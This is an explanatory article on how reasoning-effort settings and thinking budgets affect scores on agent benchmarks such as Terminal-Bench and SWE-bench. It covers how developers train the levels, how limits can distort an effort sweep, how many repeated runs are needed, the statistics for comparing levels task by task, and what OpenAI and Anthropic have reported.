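# How agent benchmark scores change with reasoning effort and thinking budgets

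## What effort settings and thinking budgets control

Reasoning effort is a setting that changes how much work a language model does to produce an answer. Developers usually offer it as a short list of named levels, from low to xhigh ("extra high") or max. Some have instead offered a thinking budget, a numerical limit on the tokens the model may use for reasoning. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, and providers charge by the token. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it stops. The choice of setting matters a good deal for agents because it applies to every step of a long job.

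Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent has to complete on a command line. With the same tasks, prompts and surrounding software, the model solved 44 tasks (49.4%) at low effort and 63 (70.8%) at xhigh, the highest level they tried. They ran each task only once per level, so both scores are rough, with 95% intervals of 39% to 60% and 61% to 79% that nearly overlap. Even so, the effort gap (the difference in score between two levels of one model) is about 21 points, and a reader who sees either score without its effort level could badly misjudge the model.

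### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by putting it inside a harness, also called a scaffold, which is software that supplies the prompts, tools and limits and calls the model in a loop. The harness sends the model the task and a description of the tools. The model generates reasoning tokens, which are text it uses to think, and then a tool call, such as a shell command. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the history and calls the model again. This continues until the model stops calling tools or the run hits a limit. On SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, Sun and colleagues allowed at most 250 model calls and $5 per run. The full record of a run, with its model calls, tool calls and results, is called a trajectory.

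The model has no memory between calls, so each new call has to process the task and every earlier command and output again. In its guide to reasoning models, OpenAI tells developers who manage this history themselves to include the original input and all output items from each response in the next request. OpenAI hides reasoning tokens from the user but bills them as output, and they take up room in the context window (the amount of text a model can process at once).

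The arithmetic is simple and a little unpleasant. Suppose the first prompt has P tokens and each step adds a tokens to the history. Call number k then reads P + (k − 1)a tokens, and a run of n calls reads

nP + a · n(n − 1)/2

tokens in total. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. With P = 3,000 and a = 2,000, a run of 15 calls reads 255,000 input tokens and a run of 30 calls reads 960,000, so twice the steps cost nearly four times the input. Providers soften this with prompt caching, a lower price for text they have recently processed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, its newest flagship, the company charges $8 per million input tokens but $0.40 for cached ones, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The history still costs something at every call.

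Higher effort can therefore increase cost by using more tokens in each call and by making more calls, each with a longer history. Among the SWE-bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, Sun and colleagues counted 14.7 model calls per run at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh.

Five agent benchmarks matter most for the study of effort. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent has to fix real issues from open-source Python projects, and tests check whether each fix works. Human reviewers vetted its 500 problems. SWE-bench Pro is harder and requires longer changes to whole repositories. Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of command-line work, with a checking program for each task. DeepSWE (Huang and colleagues, 2026) consists of original, long-horizon engineering tasks. In Tau-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer instead of repairing a repository, and has to follow a company's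 policy while it changes orders or bookings.

### Budgets, levels and adaptive thinking

A thinking budget, the easiest control to understand, sets a maximum number of tokens for reasoning. Early versions of extended thinking, the reasoning feature in Anthropic's Claude models, used one, and so did Google's Gemini 2.5. Measuring the budget in tokens helps when comparing runs, but a model with a budget of 16,000 tokens may stop after 900, so two runs with the same budget can contain very different amounts of reasoning. The budget also covers only reasoning, so it doesn't directly limit how many commands an agent runs. Anthropic has a separate "task budget" for that purpose, an advisory token allowance for the whole agentic loop.

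A thinking budget is easy to confuse with the cap on total output, which covers reasoning and visible text together. If a model reaches this cap while it is still reasoning, the user pays for the tokens and may get no answer. An agent running at high effort with a low cap may therefore fail a task only because it ran out of tokens. OpenAI recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they first try its reasoning models. Anthropic suggests starting at 64,000 for Claude Opus 5 at its top two effort levels, and at 128,000 for agentic coding on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

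A named effort level, such as low or high, does not specify a number of tokens. OpenAI introduced levels with its o-series of reasoning models and has kept them since, Google moved to thinking levels with Gemini 3, and Claude has an effort parameter. Anthropic describes effort in its reference page, *Effort*, as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, Claude still thinks about sufficiently difficult problems, but less than it would at a higher level. OpenAI likewise describes its models as adaptive at every level, using fewer tokens for simple tasks and more for complex ones. Sun and colleagues found in their runs that easy tasks still used more tokens at high effort than at low effort, and they conclude that effort works more like a fixed multiplier on computation. Both accounts can be true, since a model can use fewer tokens on easy tasks than on hard ones and still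 use too many on both.

With adaptive thinking, the model determines at each step whether to reason and for how long. Anthropic replaced fixed thinking budgets with this approach in Claude Opus 4.7, according to its *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026). In an agent run, one call might contain pages of reasoning about a bug, and the next, which only reads test output, might contain none. Current Claude models combine adaptive thinking with effort levels, which shift how readily and how deeply the model thinks. Claude Opus 4.5, a transitional model, accepted both an effort level and a thinking budget.

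According to Anthropic, effort affects every output token, including visible text, tool calls and their arguments, and thinking, and it still has an effect when thinking is off. At lower effort, Claude tends to combine several operations into one tool call, make fewer calls and skip the preamble. At higher effort, it may make more calls, explain its plan first and write longer summaries and code comments. The effort level therefore directly changes what an agent does as well as how long it thinks, whereas a limit on reasoning tokens affects the agent's actions only indirectly.

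The effort parameter applies to all tokens, but the size of its effect varies by kind of token. According to Anthropic, changing effort does not reliably shorten responses on Opus 5 and barely changes their length on Claude Fable 5.2.

OpenAI divides the controls differently. Since GPT-5, it has had a separate verbosity parameter for the length of the visible answer, introduced in *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models also have a "pro" reasoning mode, which does more work per answer and is independent of the effort level, so "GPT-5.6 Sol at high" could mean either of two configurations. Some settings that look like higher effort levels work in another way. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staffer maps out which of GPT-5.6 Sol's five reasoning levels fits*, OpenAI employee Vaibhav Srivastav describes "Ultra" for GPT-5.6 Sol as several sub-agents working in parallel on different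 parts of a task.

### Levels and defaults by developer

OpenAI's *GPT-5* model page lists four effort levels for the August 2025 model, the lowest being "minimal", which uses few or no reasoning tokens. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* page listed six, from "none" to "max". Newer models omit the lowest settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page starts at "low", and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* directs developers who relied on "none" to use "low" with that model. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which also reject "none", were released on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

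Default effort levels have also changed between models. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for the same OpenAI setting, lists medium as the default for every OpenAI reasoning model before GPT-5.1 except GPT-5 Pro, which offered only high. GPT-5.1 defaulted to none, so a developer who relied on the default and replaced "gpt-5" with "gpt-5.1" turned reasoning off.

The table lists levels and defaults for OpenAI and Anthropic models and for several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For the models taken from Sun and colleagues, it lists the levels they tested. The entry for gpt-oss comes from Tinfoil, a company that hosts open-weight models. A dash means the source gives no default.

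| Date | Model | Levels | Default | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | minimal, low, medium, high | medium | OpenAI, OpenAI |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | low, medium, high | — | Tinfoil |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | none, low, medium, high | none | Microsoft |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | low, medium, high | high | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | low, medium, high, max | high | Anthropic |
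| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high (xhigh in Claude Code) | Anthropic, Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | none, high, max | — | Sun and colleagues |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | OpenAI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | low, high, max | — | Sun and colleagues |
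| July 2026 | Inkling | none, low, medium, high, max | — | Sun and colleagues |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | none, low, high, max | — | Sun and colleagues |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | — | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high | Anthropic |
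| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | OpenAI |
| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | OpenAI |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | low up to max; no none | — | OpenAI |

"We ran the model at default settings" is a poor description of a test because Anthropic's default effort level varies by model. The default is medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 and high on every other Claude model that has the effort parameter. A request that doesn't set effort therefore runs one level lower on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5, so comparing the two at their defaults changes both the model and the effort level.

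The same model can also have different default effort settings in different products. When Opus 4.7 came out, Anthropic set the default to xhigh in Claude Code, its coding agent, but kept it at high in the API, which developers use to call the model from their own programs. A hosting company may choose another default. For example, the open-weight models Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 default to max on Tinfoil's service.

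### How training produces the levels

OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed little about how they built effort levels into their current commercial models. Developers of open-weight models have disclosed more, and Sun and colleagues summarise five quite different recipes.

The most direct effort setting is that of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models. OpenAI trained them to follow effort keywords in the system prompt, the block of instructions that comes before the user's text. The effort level is a word in the input that the model has learned to associate with a way of responding. Claude probably works similarly. Anthropic warns that changing the effort value for the whole request can invalidate the prompt cache, because the value shapes the prompt that the model receives. A setting that acted only outside the prompt would not need to invalidate the cache.

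When Alibaba's Qwen3 reaches its thinking budget, the software running the model stops the reasoning, and the model has to answer from what it has worked out so far. This makes the limit exact, but a small budget may cut off a long argument partway through, whereas a model trained to be brief would have produced a short one.

To build DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek first trained several specialist models with different length penalties and context windows. A length penalty reduces the training reward for long answers, so a specialist with a heavy penalty learns to be brief. DeepSeek then distilled the specialists into one model by training it to reproduce their behaviour. The final model's effort levels come from specialists that behave differently, and there is no particular reason why those differences should be evenly spaced.

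Kimi K3 and Inkling were both trained to limit their token use through reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises on problems and receives rewards for success. For Kimi K3, Moonshot AI gives each problem a token budget and penalises attempts that exceed it. In agentic tasks, the count includes the arguments of tool calls, such as scripts, as well as the reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling with a continuous effort value and a penalty for every token.

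A simplified formula helps to show what a cost per token does. (The actual reward for Inkling may well be more complicated.) Let s be 1 if the model solves the problem and 0 if it fails, let N be the number of tokens it generates, and let c be the cost per token that goes with a given effort value:

reward = s − cN

More thinking is then worthwhile only as long as it raises the chance of success by more than the token penalty. With c = 0.00001, an extra 10,000 tokens have to add 10 percentage points to the chance of solving the problem. With c = 0.000001, they have to add only one. The effort setting determines how much each extra token must improve the chance of success, so the number of tokens used depends on the problem. A budget like Kimi K3's works differently because there is no penalty until the trajectory exceeds the limit.

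Sun and colleagues conclude that the disclosed methods don't guarantee that a higher effort level beats a lower one on any particular task. The methods produce effort levels largely through rewards that depend on length, so they make a model reason more or less, and more reasoning tends to help on average.

"High" can therefore be a different level of effort in each model. It was the top setting in GPT-5, but GPT-5.6 Sol has two levels above it. It is the middle of three levels in Kimi K3 and the lowest level with reasoning switched on in GLM-5.2. Settings can also differ between neighbouring models from one developer. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 at medium as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high, and it calibrated the levels of Sonnet 5.5 differently again, so the same name no longer produces the same amount of thinking. In the advice reported by The Decoder, Srivastav told users that the levels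 of GPT-5.6 Sol do not correspond to those of GPT-5.5 either.

Running two models at effort settings with the same name does not make a comparison fair, and neither does running each at its top setting. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it compared the model at xhigh with Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum, IBTimes UK noted. That choice may have been reasonable, but readers cannot tell from the labels alone. Anthropic advises developers moving to one of its recent models not to reuse the previous model's setting and to run a new effort sweep, in which the same model attempts the same tasks at several levels while everything else stays fixed.

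## How to measure an agent at several effort levels

The main difficulty in an effort sweep is changing only the effort level. Agents run longer and cost more at higher effort, so a fixed limit on time, tokens or money affects the higher levels more. The steps below are in the order a tester has to take them.

### Fix the tasks, prompt and harness

The tester first chooses the tasks by a fixed rule, so that nobody can pick tasks that favor a particular result. Sun and colleagues could run only 44 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, so they sorted the task names alphabetically and took four evenly spaced ones from each of the benchmark's 11 repositories.

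The tester should also record the benchmark's version, because maintainers keep repairing tasks. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. They released the fixes as version 2.1, and scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents. If someone compared a low-effort run on 2.0 with a high-effort run on 2.1, much of the gap would come from the repairs. The release notes for Terminal-Bench 4.0 explain how its version numbers now indicate what to do with old results. If the first number changes, users have to rerun the agents because the tasks or resources have changed. If the second changes, they only need to regrade the saved runs, and if the third changes, they can keep the old scores.

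An agent's score also depends on the computing resources it is given. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Gian Segato reports that a Claude model scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with unlimited resources than under the strictest limits, with the same tasks and harness. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra memory and processing power mostly prevented crashes. Beyond that, they helped the agent solve more tasks, for instance by letting it install large software packages. Segato also noticed, without measuring it formally, that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the API slows down in heavy traffic. Running all the low-effort tasks in the morning and all the high-effort ones in the afternoon could therefore distort the comparison. Mixing the levels in random order reduces this risk and requires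 no extra runs.

### Leave room for the score to rise

If a model already solves every task at low effort, more effort can't raise its score. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, ran into this problem with ReviveBench, a benchmark in which coding agents restore software that no longer runs or rebuild industrial software from a specification. They ran Claude Opus 5 at all five effort levels on two of the rebuilding tasks, the core of a business accounting system (ERP) and the geometry engine of a 2D drawing program (CAD).

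| Task | Score at every level | Cost at low | Medium | High | Xhigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERP core | 5/5 | $1.00 | $1.85 | $2.71 | $4.37 | $4.79 |
| 2D CAD kernel | 31/31 | $6.95 | $8.09 | $7.09 | $13.36 | $15.93 |

Scores on both tasks were at the ceiling, so the sweep could measure differences in cost but not improvements in the score. Liu and colleagues explicitly warn against concluding from these results that effort is a waste of money.

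Liu and colleagues had picked the CAD task because its score of 29 out of 31 seemed to leave room for improvement. But the same two operations failed at all five effort levels. If the model were at fault, runs with such different amounts of reasoning would usually fail in at least slightly different ways. When the researchers inspected the grader, they found that it had caused both failures, and after the repair every level scored 31. Testers should therefore look at which checks fail as well as how many. Identical failures are a good reason to suspect the grader, but they don't prove it wrong, because a model can also make the same mistake every time.

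A small pilot at the lowest and highest levels will show whether there is headroom. If the tester runs every task once at low effort and keeps only those that failed, the selection will include some that failed through bad luck and would pass on a second try at the same level. Any higher level will therefore look better on these tasks than it really is. Terminal-Bench's maintainers use a safer rule. They call a task saturated when all the latest models they consider solve it five times out of five, and they removed two tasks from version 4.0 for this reason.

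### Set the effort level and confirm that it arrives

Providers use different names for their effort settings. For the GPT-5.6 models, Sun and colleagues set `reasoning.effort` when they called OpenAI's API directly and `reasoning_effort` when they went through LiteLLM, a library that passes requests to many providers. For Claude Sonnet 5, they turned on adaptive thinking and set `output_config.effort`. For the "none" effort level, they had to disable thinking explicitly.

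A wrong field name doesn't always cause an error. When Liu and colleagues set an output limit for GLM-5.3 flash, the provider accepted the field they used but silently ignored it, so the early runs had no limit. An effort setting could be ignored in the same way, and every level in the sweep would then run at the same effort. Before the Opus 5 sweep, Liu and colleagues checked the outgoing requests and confirmed that the setting reached the API and that the five levels produced five distinct requests. Another useful check is to run a few tasks at the lowest and highest levels and compare the token counts that the provider reports. If the counts are about the same, something is probably wrong.

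A setting can also reach the model correctly but have effects the tester didn't expect. In *Caution*, Mühlbacher (2026) describes running Claude Opus 4.6 at low effort on the web research benchmark of FutureSearch, a company that runs AI agents for research and forecasting. The model appeared to ignore a system prompt that told it to reason thoroughly. At medium effort, it followed the instructions on when and how to search the web. Mühlbacher warns developers not to expect Opus 4.6 at low effort to behave like Gemini 3 Pro at its low thinking level, because Claude's effort parameter also influences the model's actions, including how carefully it cross-checks results. Anthropic's documentation explained this, but he hadn't read it before he started the evaluation. His evidence is what he saw in the trajectories, so we can't tell from it how much the mistake lowered the score.

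In an effort sweep, the tester should use the same prompt at every level. If an agent follows an instruction at medium effort but not at low, that difference is part of the effect being measured. A team choosing a product may reasonably want to tune the prompt for each level, but it would then be comparing combinations of prompt and effort.

### Set limits with the highest level in mind

Every agent run needs a limit, because a stuck agent could otherwise keep spending money for days. But a limit that hardly affects results at low effort can determine them at xhigh.

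On SWE-bench Pro, Sun and colleagues limited each run to $5 and each model call to 32,000 output tokens. They followed the benchmark's scoring rule and counted a run as a failure if it cost more than $5, even if its fix passed all the tests. Among the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low to $1.24 at xhigh, a factor of about 4.5. If the cost of harder tasks rose by the same factor, any task that cost more than about $1.10 at low would exceed $5 at xhigh, and the agent would get credit only at low even if it fixed the bug at both levels.

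The token limit works differently because it cuts off a single call. At 32,000 tokens, it is half the starting point Anthropic suggests for Claude Opus 5 at its top two effort levels. In its Terminal-Bench leaderboard run, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and sometimes exceeded its output limit. The benchmark's maintainers had not enabled the 128,000-token setting and think it might have helped.

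Time limits are the hardest to interpret because they also depend on how fast the provider generates text. A model that produces 50 tokens per second can generate at most 45,000 tokens in 15 minutes, whatever its effort level. On Terminal-Bench, where each task has its own time limit, Sun and colleagues kept the standard limits for the GPT-5.6 models and Sonnet 5. They multiplied the limits by three for GLM-5.2 and Inkling, by five for Kimi K3 and by nine for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, depending on the service available from Together AI, which hosted these models. Each model had the same limits at every effort level, so the comparison between levels is reasonable. Comparing Kimi K3's score with Sol's is more doubtful, since Kimi K3 had five times as long.

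Limits like these can create a false plateau, where the score stops rising because more runs hit the limit. Suppose that, with unlimited time, an agent would solve 70 of 100 tasks at high effort and 76 at xhigh. Because xhigh is slower, the time limit stops 8 xhigh runs that would have succeeded, but only 2 at high. The agent scores 68 at both levels, and the tester wrongly concludes that xhigh adds nothing. If the limit stopped 10 such runs at xhigh, the score there would fall to 66, below the score at high.

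There is some evidence that time limits can matter this much. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues kept the same OpenAI model but switched from Codex, OpenAI's own harness, to Terminus-2, the harness Sun and colleagues used. Accuracy fell by up to 29.9 points. The gap closed when they raised the budget per task, so they attribute it to running out of time rather than to the agent's ability. They varied the harness, not the effort level, but an agent slowed by higher effort has the same problem. Sol ran in Terminus-2 with the standard limits, so some of its failures at xhigh may be timeouts.

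A limit on the number of steps can have the same effect. Liu and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 flash 100 turns to build a circuit simulator, and the simulator handled none of the ten test circuits. With 200 turns, the model passed the task. Doubling the turns didn't help on another task, writing a program that designs logic circuits, where the model still had no valid result after three hours.

To detect a false plateau, the tester should count how many runs hit each limit at each effort level. In the example with 100 tasks, the score without the limit would be between 68 and 70 at high and between 68 and 76 at xhigh, depending on how many of the stopped runs would have succeeded. The gain could therefore be as large as eight points. The tester should then rerun both levels with looser limits. If the score rises more at the higher level than at the lower one, the original limit made the gap between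 them look smaller than it was. Terminal-Bench 4.0 now gives every task eight hours, and its maintainers report that frontier models rarely or never time out.

Tight limits are sometimes appropriate. A company that will pay at most $5 to fix a bug wants to know how many bugs the agent can fix for less than that, so the plateau is a real result for that company. It is a mistake, though, to treat the same score as a measure of what the model can do at its highest effort. Even a score at "max" effort can come with limits. *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a page that summarises results on that benchmark, gives a score of 82% for Claude Mythos Preview at max effort, with limits of one million tokens per task and 32,000 output tokens per request.

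### Repeat the runs

An agent that attempts the same tasks twice at the same effort level will usually get two different scores. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using three open-weight models in two harnesses and at two temperatures, with ten runs of each configuration. The best and worst of ten runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token, and setting it to zero should in theory make the model deterministic, but the scores still varied. In one example, two runs agreed for 93 tokens and then phrased a thought slightly differently. One then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

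The scores of identical runs typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with this much noise, a tester needs about 9 runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 runs, and a 5-point difference takes 2. These numbers are for a benchmark of 500 tasks, and smaller benchmarks are noisier. If results on individual tasks varied as much on a benchmark of 89 tasks, the standard deviation would be about 3.6 points, and detecting a 5-point difference would take about 8 runs at each effort level.

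Common practice is to run each task several times. *DeltaSelect* (2026), a paper on cheaper ways to compare coding agents, reports that the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five attempts per task and that DeepSWE uses four for each configuration. Bjarnason and colleagues suspect that longer trajectories vary more because small early differences have more steps to grow. If they are right, scores vary more between runs at xhigh effort than at low, and a tester shouldn't set the number of repeats from a low-effort pilot alone.

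Repeats also can't make up for a small number of tasks. The LessWrong post *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* examines the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, where every agent has at least five attempts at each of 89 tasks. Once the 89 tasks were treated as a sample from a larger set of possible tasks, the difference between neighbouring agents was too small to distinguish from noise in 24 of 25 pairs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes 52 runs of each pairing on a single task. These runs are excellent for studying random variation, but they can't show whether a result holds for other tasks.

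### Score the runs

With several runs per task, the usual score is the average share of runs that succeed. Two other common scores, the share of tasks solved at least once and the share solved in every run, can differ from it by a lot. Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2, a coding model from Mistral, solved 63.5% of tasks on an average attempt, 76.2% at least once in five attempts, and 49.1% in all five. A tester who reports "at least once in five" at one effort level and a single attempt at another would find a gap of almost 13 points even if effort had no effect.

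The tester must also decide how to treat runs that end in an error. On Terminal-Bench, Sun and colleagues counted every run without a successful verdict from the grader as a failure. Liu and colleagues excluded 37 of their 215 main runs because they ended in gateway or quota errors, and listed them separately. Either rule can distort a sweep. Long runs are more likely to hit a network error, so counting these errors as failures penalises high effort. Excluding them tends to remove the long, difficult runs, which may make high effort look better than it is. The cleanest solution is to rerun anything that failed because of the network and to count a run that used up its allowance as a failure under that limit.

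### Compare the levels task by task

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort (85.4%) and 73 at xhigh (82.0%). Sun and colleagues report that at xhigh the model failed eight tasks it had solved at high and solved five it had failed, so 13 outcomes changed although the totals differ by only three. The model solved 68 tasks at both levels and eight at neither.

| | Solved at xhigh | Failed at xhigh |
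|---|---|---|
| Solved at high | 68 | 8 |
| Failed at high | 5 | 8 |

Is xhigh really worse than high here? The 68 tasks solved at both levels and the 8 that failed at both tell us nothing about which level is better. All the information is in the other 13, which statisticians call discordant. If the two levels were equally good, each discordant task would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a fair coin toss. The exact McNemar test asks how often 13 fair tosses would give a split at least as uneven as eight to five. There are 2¹³ = 8,192 possible sequences, and 2,380 of them contain eight or more losses, which is a probability of 0.29. An equally uneven split in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so we double it:

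p = 2 × 2,380 / 8,192 ≈ 0.58

Two equally good levels would give a split at least this uneven more than half the time, so the drop of three tasks is no evidence that xhigh is worse. It isn't evidence that the levels are equal either, because an approximate 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 4 or 5.

How many tasks would settle the matter? Let d be the share of discordant tasks, here 13/89 = 0.146, and let g be the true gap between the levels as a fraction, so that 3 points is 0.03. For each task, write +1 for a gain, −1 for a loss and 0 for no change. The average of these numbers over n tasks is the observed gap, and its standard error (its typical random error) is about √(d/n). A tester who uses the usual 5% threshold and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists, needs a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors. The 2.8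 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the threshold, and 0.84, which comes from the power. Setting g = 2.8 × √(d/n) and solving for n gives

n ≈ 7.84 d / g²

For a 3-point gap, that is 7.84 × 0.146 / 0.0009, or about 1,270 tasks. A 10-point gap requires about 115. The required number grows quickly as the gap shrinks because the formula divides by g².

| True gap | Tasks needed if d = 0.146 | Tasks needed if d = 0.30 |
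|---|---|---|
| 3 points | about 1,270 | about 2,610 |
| 5 points | about 460 | about 940 |
| 10 points | about 115 | about 235 |

These planning numbers are rough because they rest on only 13 discordant tasks. The true d could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.23, so the estimate of 1,270 tasks could be as low as 760 or as high as 2,040. The same formula also gives the smallest gap an existing benchmark can detect. At d = 0.146 and one run per level, that gap is about 11 points with 89 tasks and about 16 points with the 44 tasks that Sun and colleagues took from SWE-bench Pro.

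If the tester compared only the two totals, as though each level had attempted different tasks, a 3-point gap would require about 2,370 tasks per level, nearly twice as many as a task-by-task comparison. Sun and colleagues make the same point about the confidence intervals they print beside each score. Luna solved 44 tasks at low effort and 63 at xhigh, and the intervals for those scores nearly overlap. It failed 26 tasks at xhigh, so it can't have lost more than 26, and in that worst case it would have gained 45. Even then, the McNemar test gives p of about 0.03, and with fewer losses p would be smaller. The 21-point gap is therefore very unlikely to be luck.

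If each task is run several times, its result is a success rate rather than a single pass or fail, so the McNemar test doesn't fit. The tester can instead calculate each task's success rate at both effort levels and average the differences across tasks. To estimate the uncertainty, the tester can randomly resample the tasks with replacement thousands of times, keeping all the runs of a task together, and see how much the average varies. Treating five runs of one task as five separate tasks would be wrong because the runs share whatever makes that task easy or hard.

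A sweep over five effort levels gives ten pairs to compare. If the tester checks all of them at the 5% threshold, the chance that at least one looks significant by luck is high (about 40% if the tests were independent, which they aren't quite). It is better to decide in advance which pair matters, or to require stronger evidence from each test.

Running Sol on the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks about 15 times at each effort level would probably be enough to detect a 3-point gap on those tasks, but not on similar tasks in general. Sun and colleagues spent about $165 running Sol on Terminal-Bench at five effort levels, so repeating the whole sweep 15 times would cost around $2,500. A tester who only wants to know whether xhigh is better than high can skip the other three levels and spend the money on repeats.

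## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published

OpenAI and Anthropic run effort sweeps on their own models and often publish the results as charts, but they print few of the numbers. A typical announcement gives the score at one effort level, usually the highest, and readers have to estimate the others from the chart. Where the text gives scores at two levels on an agentic benchmark, the gaps are small (1.4, 1.7 and 4.3 points). All three start from medium or high effort, so they can't be compared with the 21-point gap that Sun and colleagues measured for GPT-5.6 Luna between low and xhigh.

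### OpenAI

In January 2025, OpenAI released o3-mini with low, medium and high effort levels (OpenAI, 2025). The model scored 48.9% on SWE-bench Verified at high effort. OpenAI published the low and medium scores only in a chart.

That 48.9% also depends heavily on the harness. At the same high effort, o3-mini scored 39% in Agentless, an open-source harness, and 61% in an internal OpenAI harness with tools, which the company describes as its attempt to get the most out of the model. This 22-point difference is about as large as Luna's whole effort gap, so a curve for o3-mini from one harness would be a poor guide to its scores in another.

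Three months later, OpenAI (2025) launched o3 and o4-mini and reported that o3's performance "keeps climbing" if it thinks for longer. Its charts of cost against performance cover AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, neither of which is agentic. Unlike a model answering a maths question in one long stretch of reasoning, an agent often needs information that it can get only by running a command or asking a customer. More thinking may well help agents too, but these charts aren't evidence for it. OpenAI ran every model at high effort on its agentic tool-use benchmarks, including Tau-bench, so those results don't show how scores change with effort.

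OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers*, released with the model in August 2025, plots SWE-bench Verified scores and labels the points by reasoning effort. The text gives only one of these scores for GPT-5, 74.9% at high effort.

OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 problems, leaving out 23 whose reference solutions didn't reliably pass on its infrastructure. If GPT-5 had failed all 23, it would have scored about 71% on the full benchmark, and if it had solved them all, about 76%. OpenAI also gave GPT-5 a short prompt that told it to verify its solutions thoroughly. A model might check its work more at higher effort anyway, so the prompt could raise scores at lower effort levels more than at higher ones and flatten the curve. OpenAI doesn't report scores across effort levels without the prompt, so we can't tell whether it did.

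In the same announcement, OpenAI warns that some tasks benefit more than others from extra reasoning. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort above low added little on fairly simple searches through long documents, but added "quite a few percentage points" on CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about scientific charts that the model could use Python to answer.

In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) included another SWE-bench Verified chart labelled by effort. GPT-5.1 scored 76.3% at high, and again the other values can only be read off the chart. This time OpenAI used all 500 problems and ran every model in a harness with the same file-editing tool. It also gave a new score for GPT-5 at high, 72.8%, which is 2.1 points below the August figure for the same model and effort level. Someone comparing GPT-5 at one effort level in the August chart with GPT-5 at another level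 in the November chart could mistake this difference for an effect of effort.

Less than a week after GPT-5.1, OpenAI added the xhigh level with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for coding agents. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) reports a score of 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified at xhigh. The software developer Simon Willison, in his own *Building more with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, also gives OpenAI's figure for high, which was 76.5%. The difference is 1.4 points, or 7 problems out of 500. This is one of the few published comparisons of two adjacent levels on an agentic benchmark. OpenAI described xhigh as thinking for "an even longer period of time" and meant it for work where waiting doesn't matter, but it didn't say how many extra tokens xhigh used.

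By April 2026, the column headings of the main tables no longer included effort labels. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives one score per benchmark, such as 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, under the model's name alone.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which introduced max effort, reports that all three sizes of the model improved with more reasoning on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which agents try to turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. In the preview's system card, a report on the models' abilities and risks, OpenAI shows a curve of scores across effort levels, where it would once have reported a single score. It says a curve gives a fuller picture of what a model can do and how much effort that takes. This reporting is an improvement, although readers still have to get most of the values from images.

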